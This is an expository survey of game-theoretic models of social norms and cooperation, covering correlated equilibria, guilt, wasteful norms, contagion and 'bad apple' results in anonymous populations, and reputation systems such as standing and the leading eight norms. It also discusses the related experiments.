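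Now suppose they follow a norm that whoever arrives first keeps the patch. The family that arrives first is ready to fight, so the other does better by giving way and getting 0 than by fighting. Nobody gets hurt, and if each family is equally likely to arrive first, each gets 2 on average.

The signal can be unrelated to grazing. *Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria* (Morsky and Akçay, 2019) models how norms could evolve among people who take events around them as cues for how to act. In *How superstitions spread* (2019), Morsky compares such norms to superstitions and says "they become real because everybody actually follows them".

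*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) analyses a version of this model with the game of chicken. In the pasture example, each family can hold back or push ahead. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 0 if both push ahead. If only one pushes ahead, it gets 3.5 and the other gets 1. Before choosing, each family privately sees an omen. Half of the time, both see the omen for holding back. Otherwise, one family, chosen at random, sees the omen for pushing ahead, and the other sees the omen for holding back.

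A family that sees the omen for pushing ahead knows that its neighbour will hold back, so it is happy to push ahead. A family that sees the omen for holding back knows there is a 2/3 chance that its neighbour has seen the same omen. Its expected payoff is 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 1 from holding back and 2/3 × 3.5 from pushing ahead. Both equal about 2.33, so it is just willing to hold back.

The families average 2.625 each when they follow the omens. Without omens, they average about 2.33 in the equilibrium where both randomise, and 2.25 in those where the same family always pushes ahead. The norm gives them a higher average than any Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, but less than the 3 they would each get if both always held back.

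The omens work only because they are private. If a family knew that both had seen the omen for holding back, it would push ahead. The families would also stop following the omens if both saw the one for holding back more than half the time. Some omens would leave the families worse off even though following them is an equilibrium. If, each time, exactly one family saw the omen for pushing ahead, the equilibrium would yield only 2.25. Morsky and Akçay also find that correlation can make a social dilemma better or worse.

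All of this assumes the families agree on how likely each combination of omens is. Gintis acknowledges that this theory doesn't apply to people who fundamentally disagree about how their society works.

### Three ways a norm could raise welfare

A norm could help the families by selecting a better equilibrium. If δ = 0.9 and both expect overgrazing, they get 0 each year. A norm that leads both to expect grim trigger raises this to 1. The norm doesn't change the game's payoffs or require anyone to care about the rule for its own sake.

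A norm can also give people better information about each other's conduct. Suppose the families can't count each other's animals and see only the noisy good-or-bad signal from the earlier example, which limits them to 2/3 each if they are always treated alike. If custom requires every family to drive its herd through the village square, and this cuts false alarms from 10 percent to 1 percent, each family can get about 0.97. A community can also assign people a status, such as being in good standing, so that a new neighbour can respond to conduct they never saw.

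Finally, a norm can change what people want, through guilt, pride or shame. Compliance may be only partial. Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe a model by Benjamin and colleagues in which people compromise between their own preference and what their social group prescribes. A family that wants 20 animals but whose group prescribes 10 will keep 17 if it gives the prescription a weight of 0.3.

Sanctions are harder to classify. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* distinguishes norms that select an equilibrium from norms that transform the payoffs, and counts sanctions among the latter. This makes sense within a single year, when the threat of a sanction makes overgrazing less attractive. In a repeated game, however, players choose whether to impose sanctions, so a norm of punishing offenders is part of an equilibrium. Guilt, by contrast, doesn't depend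 on anyone else's willingness to punish. Posner and Rasmusen, in *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions*, accordingly list guilt and shame separately from sanctions that are costly to impose.

### Can a norm make new equilibria possible?

If a norm is an equilibrium, it is one of the equilibria that the players' payoffs, patience and information already allow. Adopting it may change which equilibrium they play, but it can't add a new one. At δ = 0.4, for example, permanent overgrazing is the families' only equilibrium, so no norm in Binmore's sense can help them, even if both agree that they should keep small herds.

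Guilt can help the families by making overgrazing less rewarding. With k = 0.25, a family that overgrazes next to a restrained neighbour earns 2, but its utility is 1.5. The gain from cheating falls from 1 to 0.5, so grim trigger requires δ ≥ 1/3 instead of 1/2, and the families can cooperate. They would need twice as much guilt to show restraint in a one-year game. Guilt also reduces the damage from noise. With the shared signal described above, sufficiently patient families could get 5/6 instead of 2/3, because a smaller gain from cheating takes less punishment to deter.

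Whether creating information changes the game depends on what we count as part of the game. If the families could always have driven their herds through the square, a complete description of the game would include that option. The equilibrium in which everyone does so was then always available, and the norm only selected it. The same is true of omens that anyone could have observed. The argument that norms only select equilibria is therefore correct, but it is less informative about real communities than it seems, because people may not have thought of using the options and signals around them.

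Patient players may not need signals such as omens. In the game of chicken above, the families could agree that both hold back every year and that, if one pushes ahead, it must hold back every year afterward while the other pushes ahead. A family that broke the agreement would gain 0.5 once and then lose 2 per year, so δ ≥ 0.2 is enough to sustain the full payoff of 3 each. Omens are most useful to people who are very impatient or who won't meet again.

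### Are internalised norms doing the work?

One might object that if guilt makes new equilibria possible, the norm itself contributes nothing. People who feel guilty enough about overgrazing don't face a prisoner's dilemma. And a theorist who can add guilt to the payoffs at will can explain any amount of cooperation after the fact.

Bicchieri and Sontuoso argue that a social norm differs from a fixed taste for fairness or kindness because the preference to comply depends on expectations. A family with k = 1 shows restraint when it is 80 percent sure that its neighbour will too, and overgrazes when it is only 70 percent sure. Its sensitivity to guilt is the same in both cases, so tastes alone can't explain the change in its behaviour.

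Researchers can also measure these expectations separately from behaviour, which limits how freely a theorist can invent them. Krupka and Weber paid participants to guess how appropriate others would consider various ways of dividing money. They used the answers to predict how a different group would divide it.

In a 2010 experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez, one player proposed how to share 10 dollars and another could accept or reject the proposal. The proposer could choose an equal split, keep 8 dollars, or let a coin toss decide between the two. Most participants expected others to regard both the equal split and the coin toss as fair. Proposers chose the coin toss most often when responders would know they had. When responders would see only the resulting split, proposers most often chose to keep 8 dollars. Many proposers followed the norm only when others could tell whether they had,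 which suggests that guilt alone was too weak to make them comply.

There is further evidence against relying on guilt alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that beliefs about honesty, which people typically acquire as children, often fail to predict honest behaviour. They should predict it if, as the sociologist Talcott Parsons thought, people internalise norms from childhood and then follow them out of an inner need.

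Internalised norms still matter when others can't observe what someone does. Gintis gives the example of police officers who must report every criminal they catch. Suppose filing a report is worth 10 to an officer, but a bribe or loyalty to a friend can make letting the criminal go worth as much as 14. Officers who care only about their own gain will sometimes let criminals go, and nobody else knows when they are tempted. Officers who value honesty at more than 4 will report everyone they catch.

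### Norms that make people worse off

Social scientists have often explained norms by their benefits. For example, the economist George Akerlof argued that sharecropping, in which tenants keep part of the harvest, gives them more reason to work than a fixed wage would. But a rule can meet any of the definitions above and still be inefficient. Bicchieri points to corruption, which can persist even when it brings a society close to collapse.

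Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* that punishment doesn't favour useful norms. They studied "moralistic" strategies, which follow a rule and punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish. If the punishment is severe enough, these strategies can make any behaviour evolutionarily stable, whether or not it benefits the group.

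Suppose a village requires every family to burn hay worth 3 each year, which helps nobody. The other villagers inflict a loss of 10 on any family that refuses, and on anyone who doesn't take part in the punishment. A family that keeps its hay saves 3 and loses 10. Refusing to punish also loses a family 10, so families will punish as long as doing so loses them less than that. So every family burns its hay, and nobody ever has to punish anyone. None of this depends on whether the rule benefits the group, so the same threats would work equally well for a rule against overgrazing.

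The threat against non-punishers is essential because it prevents second-order free-riding. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that if people punish only because they privately gain more than they lose by it, punishment can spread at first but never becomes very common.

Harmful norms can survive even when nobody punishes those who break them. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that foot-binding in China was a convention that governed whom people could marry. Families bound their daughters' feet because the families of potential husbands expected it. Parents who stopped alone would have hurt their daughter's chances of marriage, but everyone would have been better off if all families had stopped together. Once enough families in a community pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, the practice could end within a generation.

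People may also misjudge each other's views and so uphold a norm that few of them support. In a study that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, all the landlords interviewed were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would.

Even a norm that is Pareto efficient can favour one group over another. Helbing and Johansson (2010), in *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions*, model two groups that prefer different behaviour but care even more about behaving alike, such as beachgoers who prefer swimsuits and others who prefer to be naked. A shared norm requires one group to give up what it prefers, and which group does so depends partly on their relative power.

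A 2017 experiment by Abbink and colleagues tested whether people would punish others to enforce a wasteful norm. Students in Melbourne played a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each received 30 units per round and could contribute up to 20. In one version, every contributed unit paid 0.25 to each member, so contributions redistributed money without changing the group's total. In the other, it paid 0.2 to each, so the group lost a fifth of everything it contributed. In some groups, members could also spend 1 unit to reduce another member's earnings by 3.

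The option to punish raised average contributions from 1.6 to 5.6 units in the neutral version and from 0.7 to 3.4 in the wasteful one. As in ordinary public goods games, high contributors did most of the punishing, and low contributors were the main targets. In the wasteful version, the additional contributions cost each participant an average of 10.8 units over the experiment, not counting losses from punishment.

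To find out whether a norm caused this, Abbink and colleagues showed the instructions for the wasteful version to 115 other people and asked them to rate how appropriate each possible contribution was, rewarding them for matching the most common answer. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, even though it was the only efficient choice. Some also saw how a real group had played the first 19 rounds. Among those who saw a group that could punish, people who saw more punishment rated contributing nothing as more inappropriate.

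The ratings don't show whether the original players were following a social norm or a personal belief that one should be generous whatever others think. The norm was fairly weak. Even with punishment, people in the wasteful version contributed only about a sixth of what they could have, and the extra contributions cost them less than 2 percent of the money they received. But the players had no history together and couldn't talk. They seem to have brought in the idea that contributing is good from situations where it usually is, and punished people for not contributing even though contributing was wasteful in this game.

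## Cooperation among strangers who keep no records

The two families on the pasture can respond to each other's conduct because they will still be neighbours next year. Traders in a large market may deal with each other only once. A trader who cheats then has little to fear from the victim, so other people have to punish the cheater, and they may not know what happened.

Game theorists study this problem with random matching, a model that Rosenthal introduced in 1979. In every period, a random draw sorts N people into pairs, and each pair plays the prisoner's dilemma once. Players see only what their own partner does. If matching is anonymous, they also can't tell whether they have met their partner before.

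### Contagion

People in an anonymous population cannot single out a cheat, but they can respond to cheating by punishing everyone. Kandori showed in 1992 that this threat can sustain cooperation. Under a contagion strategy, a player cooperates until they encounter a defection and then defects against every later partner. If Ann cheats Bob, Bob defects against the next person he meets, that person does the same, and eventually someone defects against Ann.

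The number of defectors roughly doubles each period at first, because almost every defector meets a cooperator and turns them into a defector. Defection reaches most of a population of 1,000 in about ten periods, and most of a population of a million in about twenty. With g = ℓ = 1, Ann earns 2 per period instead of 1 while most of her partners still cooperate, and close to 0 after that. The threat deters her if δ is at least about 0.69 in a group of four, 0.93 in a population of 1,000 and 0.965 in a population of a million. As Wolitzky explains, contagion strategies form a Nash equilibrium when (1 − δ) log N is small, so players don't need to be extremely patient even in very large populations.

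### Would the victim pass it on?

The threat is credible only if Bob is willing to spread the defection, and he may prefer to slow it down. Suppose that g = ℓ = 0.2, δ = 0.99 and there are 1,000 players. After Ann cheats Bob in the first period, they are the only two defectors. If both defect in the second period, there will probably be four defectors in the third. If Bob cooperates once, there will probably be three, and the contagion will take about 0.4 periods longer to reach everyone. Bob can earn 1.2 per period from cooperators during the delay, which adds about 0.45 to his discounted payoff, more than the 0.2 he gives up by cooperating once.

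A player who meets a defector may not want to punish by defecting in turn, because that spreads defection and destroys cooperation the player could still benefit from. Ellison solved this problem in 1994 by weakening the punishment until a player who had seen only cooperation would be indifferent about defecting first. A player who has seen a defection knows that others have already switched, which leaves less cooperation to protect, and so prefers to defect too.

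Players can weaken the punishment by using a public random draw that occasionally returns everyone to cooperation, or by dividing time into separate games. In the example, they could run 19 games in rotation, with the first game in periods 1, 20, 39 and so on. A defection in one game affects only that game, whose next round is 19 periods away and so has a weight of 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83. At that weight, the punishment is just enough to deter Ann from defecting first, but the benefit of slowing the contagion is too small and too distant to sway Bob.

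Contagion has a different problem when sellers choose between high and low quality and buyers decide whether to buy. A buyer who receives low quality in the first period will conclude that only this seller has cheated. The next seller will almost certainly deliver high quality, so the buyer has no reason to stop buying. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing Social Norms*, solve this problem with a long trust-building phase, during which cheating doesn't trigger contagion. When the phase ends, a buyer who has seen cheating can believe that the cheating began long ago and that many others are about to switch too.

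Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky proved a full folk theorem for anonymous random matching in 2020. In their model, players can detect some individual deviations without knowing who anyone is. For example, if the agreement allows exactly one player to defect for a long stretch, a second defector raises the frequency of defection enough for the others to notice.

### People who always defect

Kandori warned that "a little bit of noise" would make cooperation under contagion collapse. Ellison's version can survive rare, independent mistakes because cooperation restarts after each spell of defection. But Ellison acknowledged that it would fail if even a single "crazy" player always defected. A population of 1,000 in which each person has a 1 percent chance of being such a player will almost certainly contain at least one.

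*Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky 2020) shows that no other strategy solves the problem in a large anonymous population. If each person independently has a fixed chance of being a committed defector, however small, the average payoff in every Nash equilibrium approaches that of mutual defection as the population grows, no matter how patient the players are.

The proof compares rational players with committed defectors. With g = ℓ = 1, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises their partner's by 2. Let u(n) be the average payoff of the rational players when n players are committed defectors.

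1. Committed defectors benefit from other people's cooperation at least as often as rational players do, because nobody can recognise them. But they never pay the cost of cooperating, so they earn at least 2u(n).
2. If a rational player imitates a committed defector, everyone else's experience is the same as if there were n + 1 committed defectors. The imitator therefore earns at least 2u(n + 1).
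3. In equilibrium, imitation can't pay. The expected value of u(n) must therefore be at least twice the expected value of u(n + 1).
4. In a large population, nobody can predict the number of committed defectors precisely. Among 10,000 people who each have a 1 percent chance of being one, 101 committed defectors are almost as likely as 100. The expected values of u(n) and u(n + 1) are therefore nearly equal, and the first can be at least twice the second only if both are close to 0.

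With these payoffs, a rational player's average payoff is at most twice the probability of the most likely number of committed defectors among the other players. If each person has a 1 percent chance of being a committed defector, this limit is about 0.25 for 1,000 people, 0.08 for 10,000 and 0.008 for a million.

The obstacle is uncertainty about how many players are committed defectors, not the number itself. If everyone knew that a population of 1,000 contained exactly ten committed defectors, the extra defections would eventually reveal an eleventh person who always defected. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect that sufficiently patient rational players could then earn about 0.98 each.

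People could also form smaller groups, which are less likely to include a committed defector but offer fewer opportunities to trade. If the gains from trade are proportional to group size and the members use contagion strategies, the best size for very patient players is about 1 divided by the probability that a person is a committed defector. If that probability is 1 percent, the best size is about 100 people, and a group that size has only a 37 percent chance of containing no committed defector. If it contains even one, cooperation eventually collapses.

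### When people recognise each other

Most people can recognise someone they have dealt with before. Each pair can then play grim trigger separately, so one person's defection affects only that relationship. But any two members of a population of 1,000 meet only once every 999 periods on average. With g = ℓ = 1, the threat of losing one partner's cooperation deters defection only if δ is at least 0.999. Contagion required a δ of only about 0.93, but it fails if some players always defect.

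Sugaya and Wolitzky show that if committed defectors may be present, community enforcement mostly fails at discount factors between these two values, even among people who recognise each other. In the sharpest version of their result, which Wolitzky reports, the average payoff again falls towards 0 when (1 − δ)N is large. Under the same condition, any two people meet too rarely to discipline each other. At δ = 0.99, for example, payoffs more than about 100 periods away matter little, while two members of a population of 10,000 meet once every 10,000 periods.

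The reason is that each player learns only whether one partner cooperated in each period. Gathering useful information about N people takes on the order of N periods, so the threat of punishment is too distant to matter. The result is the same if players also see the latest actions of a few randomly chosen members. Information about their next partner can be much more useful, because it arrives when they need it.

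Even perfect information isn't enough to sustain cooperation if the group can't target its punishments. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, consider a large group whose members can contribute to a public good and send each other money. If some people never contribute or send money, rewards for contributors can't sustain contributions. Members pay the rewards to each other, so the rewards don't raise the group's average payoff, and someone who neither contributes nor pays rewards still does better than average. Rational members would then rather imitate the free riders. Involuntary fines can solve the problem because they push a free rider's payoff below the average. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who recognise a defector can do the same by refusing to cooperate with that person while still cooperating with each other.

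### Gossip

People can learn about each other much faster if they talk. Suppose each player keeps a blacklist of those they believe have cheated a rational player. Partners compare lists before they act and defect only against people on those lists. News of a defection then spreads through the population about as fast as contagion does, but players punish only the defector. If 1 percent of the population always defects, the others can eventually earn about 0.99 each.

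Sugaya and Wolitzky show that gossip can sustain cooperation when (1 − δ) log N is small. For 10,000 people at δ = 0.99, this is about 0.09, while (1 − δ)N is 100. Gossip helps this much because a conversation can include an opinion about every member of the population, so the amount of information in it grows with N. The simple blacklist is only an approximate equilibrium because a player may still gain slightly by deviating. Sugaya and Wolitzky also construct an exact equilibrium with much more complicated strategies.

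Gossip also has to be honest to support cooperation. Under permanent contagion, Bob has no reason to tell his next partner that Ann cheated him, because he plans to defect on that partner and a warning would give him away. Wolitzky describes work by Lippert and Spagnolo showing that players can have a reason to report a defection if the punishment is temporary. Ali and Miller similarly found that a group can induce its members to report truthfully on each other if it ostracizes offenders temporarily, but not if it does so permanently. Some forgiveness may therefore be necessary for a community to learn whom to punish.

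### Accidents and small stakes

Cooperation can also fail through bad luck, even if nobody always defects. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) studies a very large population in which two partners succeed with probability p if both cooperate and fail if either defects. Before acting, players see their partner's past successes and failures, but not who was to blame for a failure. These players therefore have a limited record, unlike Kandori's.

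In their version of contagion, a failure turns a cooperator into a permanent defector only some of the time, just often enough to deter cheating. Newcomers start as cooperators and gradually replace people who leave, so defection never takes over completely. Two players cooperate only if both are still cooperators. If players expect to stay long enough, the average payoff is μ², where μ is the share of cooperators:

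μ = (1 + g)/2 + √[((1 + g)/2)² − g/p].

This formula applies when p ≥ 4g/(1 + g)². If p is lower, the community can't sustain any cooperation. For two patient people who always play with each other, the earlier loss formula gives 1 − g(1 − p)/p, if this is positive. With a 5 percent chance that an honest attempt fails, the average payoffs are:

| Gain from defecting (g) | Fixed partnership | Community |
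|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.884 |
| 0.7 | 0.963 | 0 |

The community does worse because one pair's bad luck spreads to others. A cooperator who meets a defector will defect in self-defence, and the resulting failure may turn the cooperator into a permanent defector too. Letting players refuse to deal with a defector without harming their own record prevents this and, at g = 0.5, raises the community's payoff from 0.884 to 0.948.

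Fixed partnerships always do better in this comparison, but dealing with many people can have other advantages, such as access to specialists. If those advantages are the same for all activities, community enforcement is best suited to activities where the temptation to cheat is low relative to the value of cooperating. Fudenberg and Wolitzky argue that these are likely to be low-stakes dealings, such as giving advice or recommending someone for a job.

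This conclusion depends on Fudenberg and Wolitzky's assumption that two partners don't defect when both would do better by cooperating and neither would then have a reason to deviate. Without this assumption, a community can do as well as fixed partnerships in some cases. Its members cooperate unless both partners are in bad standing, so bad luck doesn't spread to people in good standing. But two partners in bad standing must then defect on each other even though they would prefer to cooperate.

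### Experiments with changing partners

In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, Duffy and Ochs (2008) tested whether strangers would use contagion to sustain cooperation. Students at the University of Pittsburgh played a prisoner's dilemma with g = ℓ = 1 that continued after each round with probability 0.9. In some sessions, they kept the same partner for a whole game. In others, they changed partners at random after every round and learned nothing about their new partner's past. Most sessions had 14 people and others had 6. Contagion could sustain full cooperation in groups of up to 30.

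In the first round, cooperation was about equally common with fixed and changing partners, but the two conditions then diverged. In groups of 14, players with fixed partners cooperated more than 50 percent of the time over the whole session, and those with changing partners only 7.5 percent. Groups of six did no better than groups of 14. When Duffy and Ochs switched players from fixed to changing partners partway through a session, cooperation fell sharply at once. It rose again just as quickly when they switched players the other way.

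Many players were willing to cooperate if enough others did, but too few others did. In three additional sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked players how many of the 13 others would have to cooperate in a one-shot game before they would too. Between half and nearly four fifths of the players in each session named a number, and the median was 8. The same people then played the repeated game with changing partners and cooperated only about 4 percent of the time.

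Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their participants also changed partners at random and played anonymously, but most played in groups of four, with g = ℓ = 1/3 and a continuation probability of 0.95. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, first-round cooperation in these groups was stable over five games and somewhat higher than expected even with fixed partners. Their estimates from other experiments imply that about 65 percent of inexperienced players would cooperate in the first round with a fixed partner at these payoffs. In a group of 14 that played only one game, cooperation was lower and closer to what one would expect in a one-shot game.

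The different parameters probably explain much of the gap between the two experiments. In Camera and Casari's groups of four, contagion deters a first defection if δ is above about 0.44, and the actual δ was far higher, at 0.95. In Duffy and Ochs's groups, the threshold is about 0.74 with six players and 0.82 with 14, much closer to the actual 0.9. Even without repetition, people cooperate more at Camera and Casari's payoffs. Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates imply that about 28 percent of people would cooperate in a seventh one-shot game with those payoffs, compared with 17 percent with Duffy and Ochs's.

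Much of the cooperation in Camera and Casari's groups may not have depended on a threat. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that in a later analysis, unconditional cooperation was the most common strategy, accounting for 34 percent of behaviour. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous action, together accounted for another 34 percent. *Cooperative strategies in anonymous economies* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2012) likewise concludes that grim trigger describes individual behaviour poorly and that people use a wide variety of strategies.

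Camera and Casari also tested whether it helps to know who did what. By the last game, groups of four cooperated significantly more when everyone could see each member's actions and identity than when they saw everyone's actions without names, or saw only their own partner's actions. Players who could see identities responded to how a partner had treated others, but more strongly to how that partner had treated them. In the second round, they cooperated with 89 percent of new partners who had cooperated with someone else in the first round, and with 62 percent of those who had defected. When they met their first-round partner again, the figures were 96 and 40 percent.

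## What must be known about a stranger for reputation to work

In a very large market, two people who trade once will almost certainly never meet again. Contagion doesn't deter defection either, because a defection that passes from partner to partner will never reach the person who started it. People have a reason to cooperate only if their next partner can see a record, meaning some information about their past.

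Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, classify records by what can change them:

- A first-order record depends only on the player's own actions.
- A second-order record also depends on what each partner did in the same match.
- An interdependent record can also depend on the partner's own record at the time.

An eBay rating reflects how a trader behaved but not how the trader's earlier partners had behaved, so it is a first-order record. Airbnb users can also look up the feedback a partner left for others, which gives them second-order information.

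### Good and bad standing

A second-order record is enough to support full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In a scheme that Wolitzky describes, everyone starts in good standing. Players keep it as long as each of their matches ends in mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and otherwise they lose it forever. Players cooperate when both are in good standing and defect in every other match.

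Suppose Ann and her partner are both in good standing. If Ann cheats, she gains g today but loses 1 in every later period, because all future partners will defect on her. She therefore cooperates if δ ≥ g/(1 + g), the same condition as for grim trigger between two fixed partners. With g = ℓ = 1, δ ≥ 1/2 is enough in a population of any size, while contagion required a δ of about 0.93 in a population of 1,000.

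If Ann meets someone in bad standing, she expects that person to defect. If she also defects, she gets 0 and stays in good standing. Cooperating would give her −ℓ and ruin her record, so she has no reason to be lenient.

A player in bad standing can't regain good standing and faces defection from everyone, so their best reply is to defect. Nobody has to record the standing of past partners, because a partner in bad standing always defects, which reveals their standing.

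Permanent bad standing works poorly once records contain errors. Suppose people take part for 100 periods on average and errors turn 1 percent of good records bad each period. About half the population would be in bad standing at any time, and the average payoff would be only about 0.25. Clark and colleagues therefore let players regain good standing after a fixed number of mutual defections. With g = 1, two mutual defections are enough to deter cheating, which leaves only about 2 percent of people in bad standing and raises the average payoff to about 0.96.

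### Why a list of someone's own actions is often not enough

A first-order record doesn't show whether a player defected on a cooperator or on a known cheat, so any penalty for cheating also falls on people who defect to punish cheats. Suppose a recorded defection lowers a player's future payoffs by an amount worth L today. To deter players from cheating a cooperator, L must be at least g, the gain from cheating. But players will defect on a defector only if L is at most ℓ, the loss from cooperating instead. Both conditions can hold only if g ≤ ℓ.

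With g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, for example, a penalty must be at least 1 to deter cheating. A player who meets a known cheat would rather lose 0.5 by cooperating than take that penalty for defecting, so nobody punishes cheats and the penalty disappears.

Clark and colleagues prove that if g ≥ ℓ, the only strict equilibrium with first-order records is for everyone to defect always. An equilibrium is strict if every player does worse by deviating, so it doesn't rely on anyone being indifferent. The result covers many everyday exchanges. When two people can each do the other a favour, a person who does one gives up the same amount whether or not the other does one too, so g = ℓ.

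Takahashi showed in 2010 that players can still cooperate when g ≥ ℓ if they are always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, show that such equilibria fail when a small share of people follow fixed strategies regardless of their payoffs. A person whose past includes more defections is then more likely to defect again. If g > ℓ, people gain the most from defecting against those who are likely to cooperate. They therefore treat a person with a bad record better than one with a good record, so someone who always defects does best.

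If g < ℓ, cooperation is possible but may not survive errors. Suppose that errors leave a share d of the population in bad standing, and that everyone else cooperates only with cooperators. Even a person with the best possible record can cooperate with only a share 1 − d of partners. In the other matches, this person defects and takes a penalty worth at least g, so their average payoff is at most 1 − d − dg. This payoff must be at least the population average, (1 − d)², which is also what a newcomer can expect. That requires g ≤ 1 − d, so if g is 1 or more, any positive d makes cooperation impossible.

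Clark and colleagues find an exception to this limit. If ℓ is greater than g + g², people who are one recorded defection away from permanent bad standing will cooperate even with defectors to protect their records, so fewer people fall into bad standing. At g = 1.5, ℓ must be above 3.75. They derive both the limit and the exception by assuming that partners don't both defect when they could do better by agreeing to cooperate, a condition they compare to renegotiation-proofness.

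People often know only a few things about a stranger. In Heller and Mohlin's model, players see a small random sample of a partner's past matches. They cooperate if they see no defections, defect if they see two or more, and sometimes defect if they see one. Whether very patient players can sustain full cooperation in this way depends on what the sample, here of at least two matches, contains:

| What players see about each sampled match | When they can sustain cooperation |
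|---|---|
| The partner's action | g < ℓ |
| Whether both players cooperated | g < (1 + ℓ)/2 |
| Both players' actions | g < (1 + ℓ)/2 |
| The partner's action, but only if the other player cooperated | Always |

More information about a partner can make cooperation harder to sustain. With g = 2 and ℓ = 2.5, players can sustain cooperation if they see only the partner's actions, but not if they also see what was done to the partner. The most useful sample leaves out how the partner treated defectors, so players can punish defectors without damaging their own reputations.

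### Walking away

First-order records work much better if people can refuse to deal with a cheat. Suppose either player can also exit, which gives both 0.2 whatever the other does. A player loses good standing only by defecting. Players in good standing cooperate with each other and exit when they meet anyone else.

Exiting doesn't hurt a player's record, but nobody wants to exit when they could get 1 from a cooperative partner, so the record doesn't need to show why someone exited. A player who cheats gains g once and then gets 0.2 instead of 1 in every later period. With g = 1, this deters cheating if δ is at least 5/9, whatever the value of ℓ.

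Clark and colleagues connect this result to a debate about human evolution. Boyd, Gintis and others have argued that people must care about more than their own payoffs to enforce cooperation, partly because observers find it hard to tell justified punishment from cheating. Baumard and Guala think people mostly avoid cheats instead of punishing them. The model partly supports both sides, since the difficulty of recognizing justified punishment is serious in the plain prisoner's dilemma but disappears when people can leave.

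### Image scoring, standing and the leading eight

Evolutionary biologists study the same problem under the name indirect reciprocity. In their standard model, a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Each person has a good or bad reputation, which changes according to how they act as a donor. Strategies that earn more become more common, and a strategy is evolutionarily stable if any rare alternative earns less.

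In 1998, Nowak and Sigmund proposed image scoring, in which a person's reputation improves whenever they help someone and worsens whenever they refuse. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* describes an experiment by Wedekind and Milinski in which participants cooperated more with people who had helped others. But an image score is a first-order record, so people who refuse to help a cheat damage their own reputations. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* explains that later models showed image scoring can't keep cooperation stable once people make mistakes.

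A more forgiving rule, generous scoring, comes close. Under this rule, people who refuse to help lose their good reputation only with probability c/b. On average, a donor is a recipient once before the next chance to donate, so a good reputation is worth b in the meantime. Refusing to help therefore saves c and has an expected loss of c/b × b = c. Donors are indifferent, so they are willing to help good people and refuse bad ones. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* finds that no first-order rule can do better than this borderline case.

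In 1986, the economist Robert Sugden had already described an alternative called standing. A person in good standing loses it only by refusing to help someone else in good standing, so they can refuse to help a cheat without losing it.

In 2004, Ohtsuki and Iwasa examined 4,096 combinations of a rule for acting and a rule for judging others. Only eight of them, now known as the leading eight, were evolutionarily stable and led to high levels of cooperation. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) summarises what the eight have in common. Good people help each other and keep their good reputations by doing so. Anyone who refuses to help a good person becomes bad. A good person may refuse to help a bad one without penalty, and a bad person can become good again by helping a good one.

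Under these rules, refusing to help a good person saves c but on average loses one gift worth b before the donor can make amends. Since b is larger than c, helping pays. The eight norms differ only in how people judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient, and in what happens when both are bad:

| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Both bad: donor should | Both bad: donor helps | Both bad: donor refuses |
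|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (Standing) | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| L2 (Consistent Standing) | Bad | Help | Good | Bad |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | Good | Refuse | Good | Good |
| L4 | Good | Refuse | Bad | Good |
| L5 | Bad | Refuse | Good | Good |
| L6 (Stern Judging) | Bad | Refuse | Bad | Good |
| L7 (Staying) | Good | Refuse | Bad | Bad |
| L8 (Judging) | Bad | Refuse | Bad | Bad |

Glynatsi and colleagues report that people mostly act in line with the shared principles, but the evidence is mixed on whether they approve of those who refuse to help a bad person.

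A community could also forgive bad people without waiting for them to help anyone. *The Other Side of the Coin* (Glaubitz and Fu, 2024) studies norms under which a bad person can become good by being refused help. This repairs mistakes sooner and raises cooperation, but it also benefits people who never help. If half of all reputation updates concern the recipient, someone who always refuses is in good standing half the time and earns b/2 per gift opportunity, compared with b − c for cooperators. The norm is then stable only if a gift's benefit, b, is more than twice its cost, c.

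### When people disagree about reputations

The leading eight were derived for communities in which everyone agrees on who is good. Suppose instead that each person forms a private opinion, and that Dan mistakenly thinks Bob is bad while Carla thinks he is good. Ann then helps Bob. Under Stern Judging, Carla concludes that Ann is good, and Dan concludes that she is bad. If Eve later refuses to help Ann, Dan will think Eve is good and Carla will think she is bad, so Dan's mistake about Bob has led them to disagree about Ann and Eve too.

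In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) found that most of the leading eight social norms fail to evolve under these conditions, and that those that do evolve can't sustain full cooperation.

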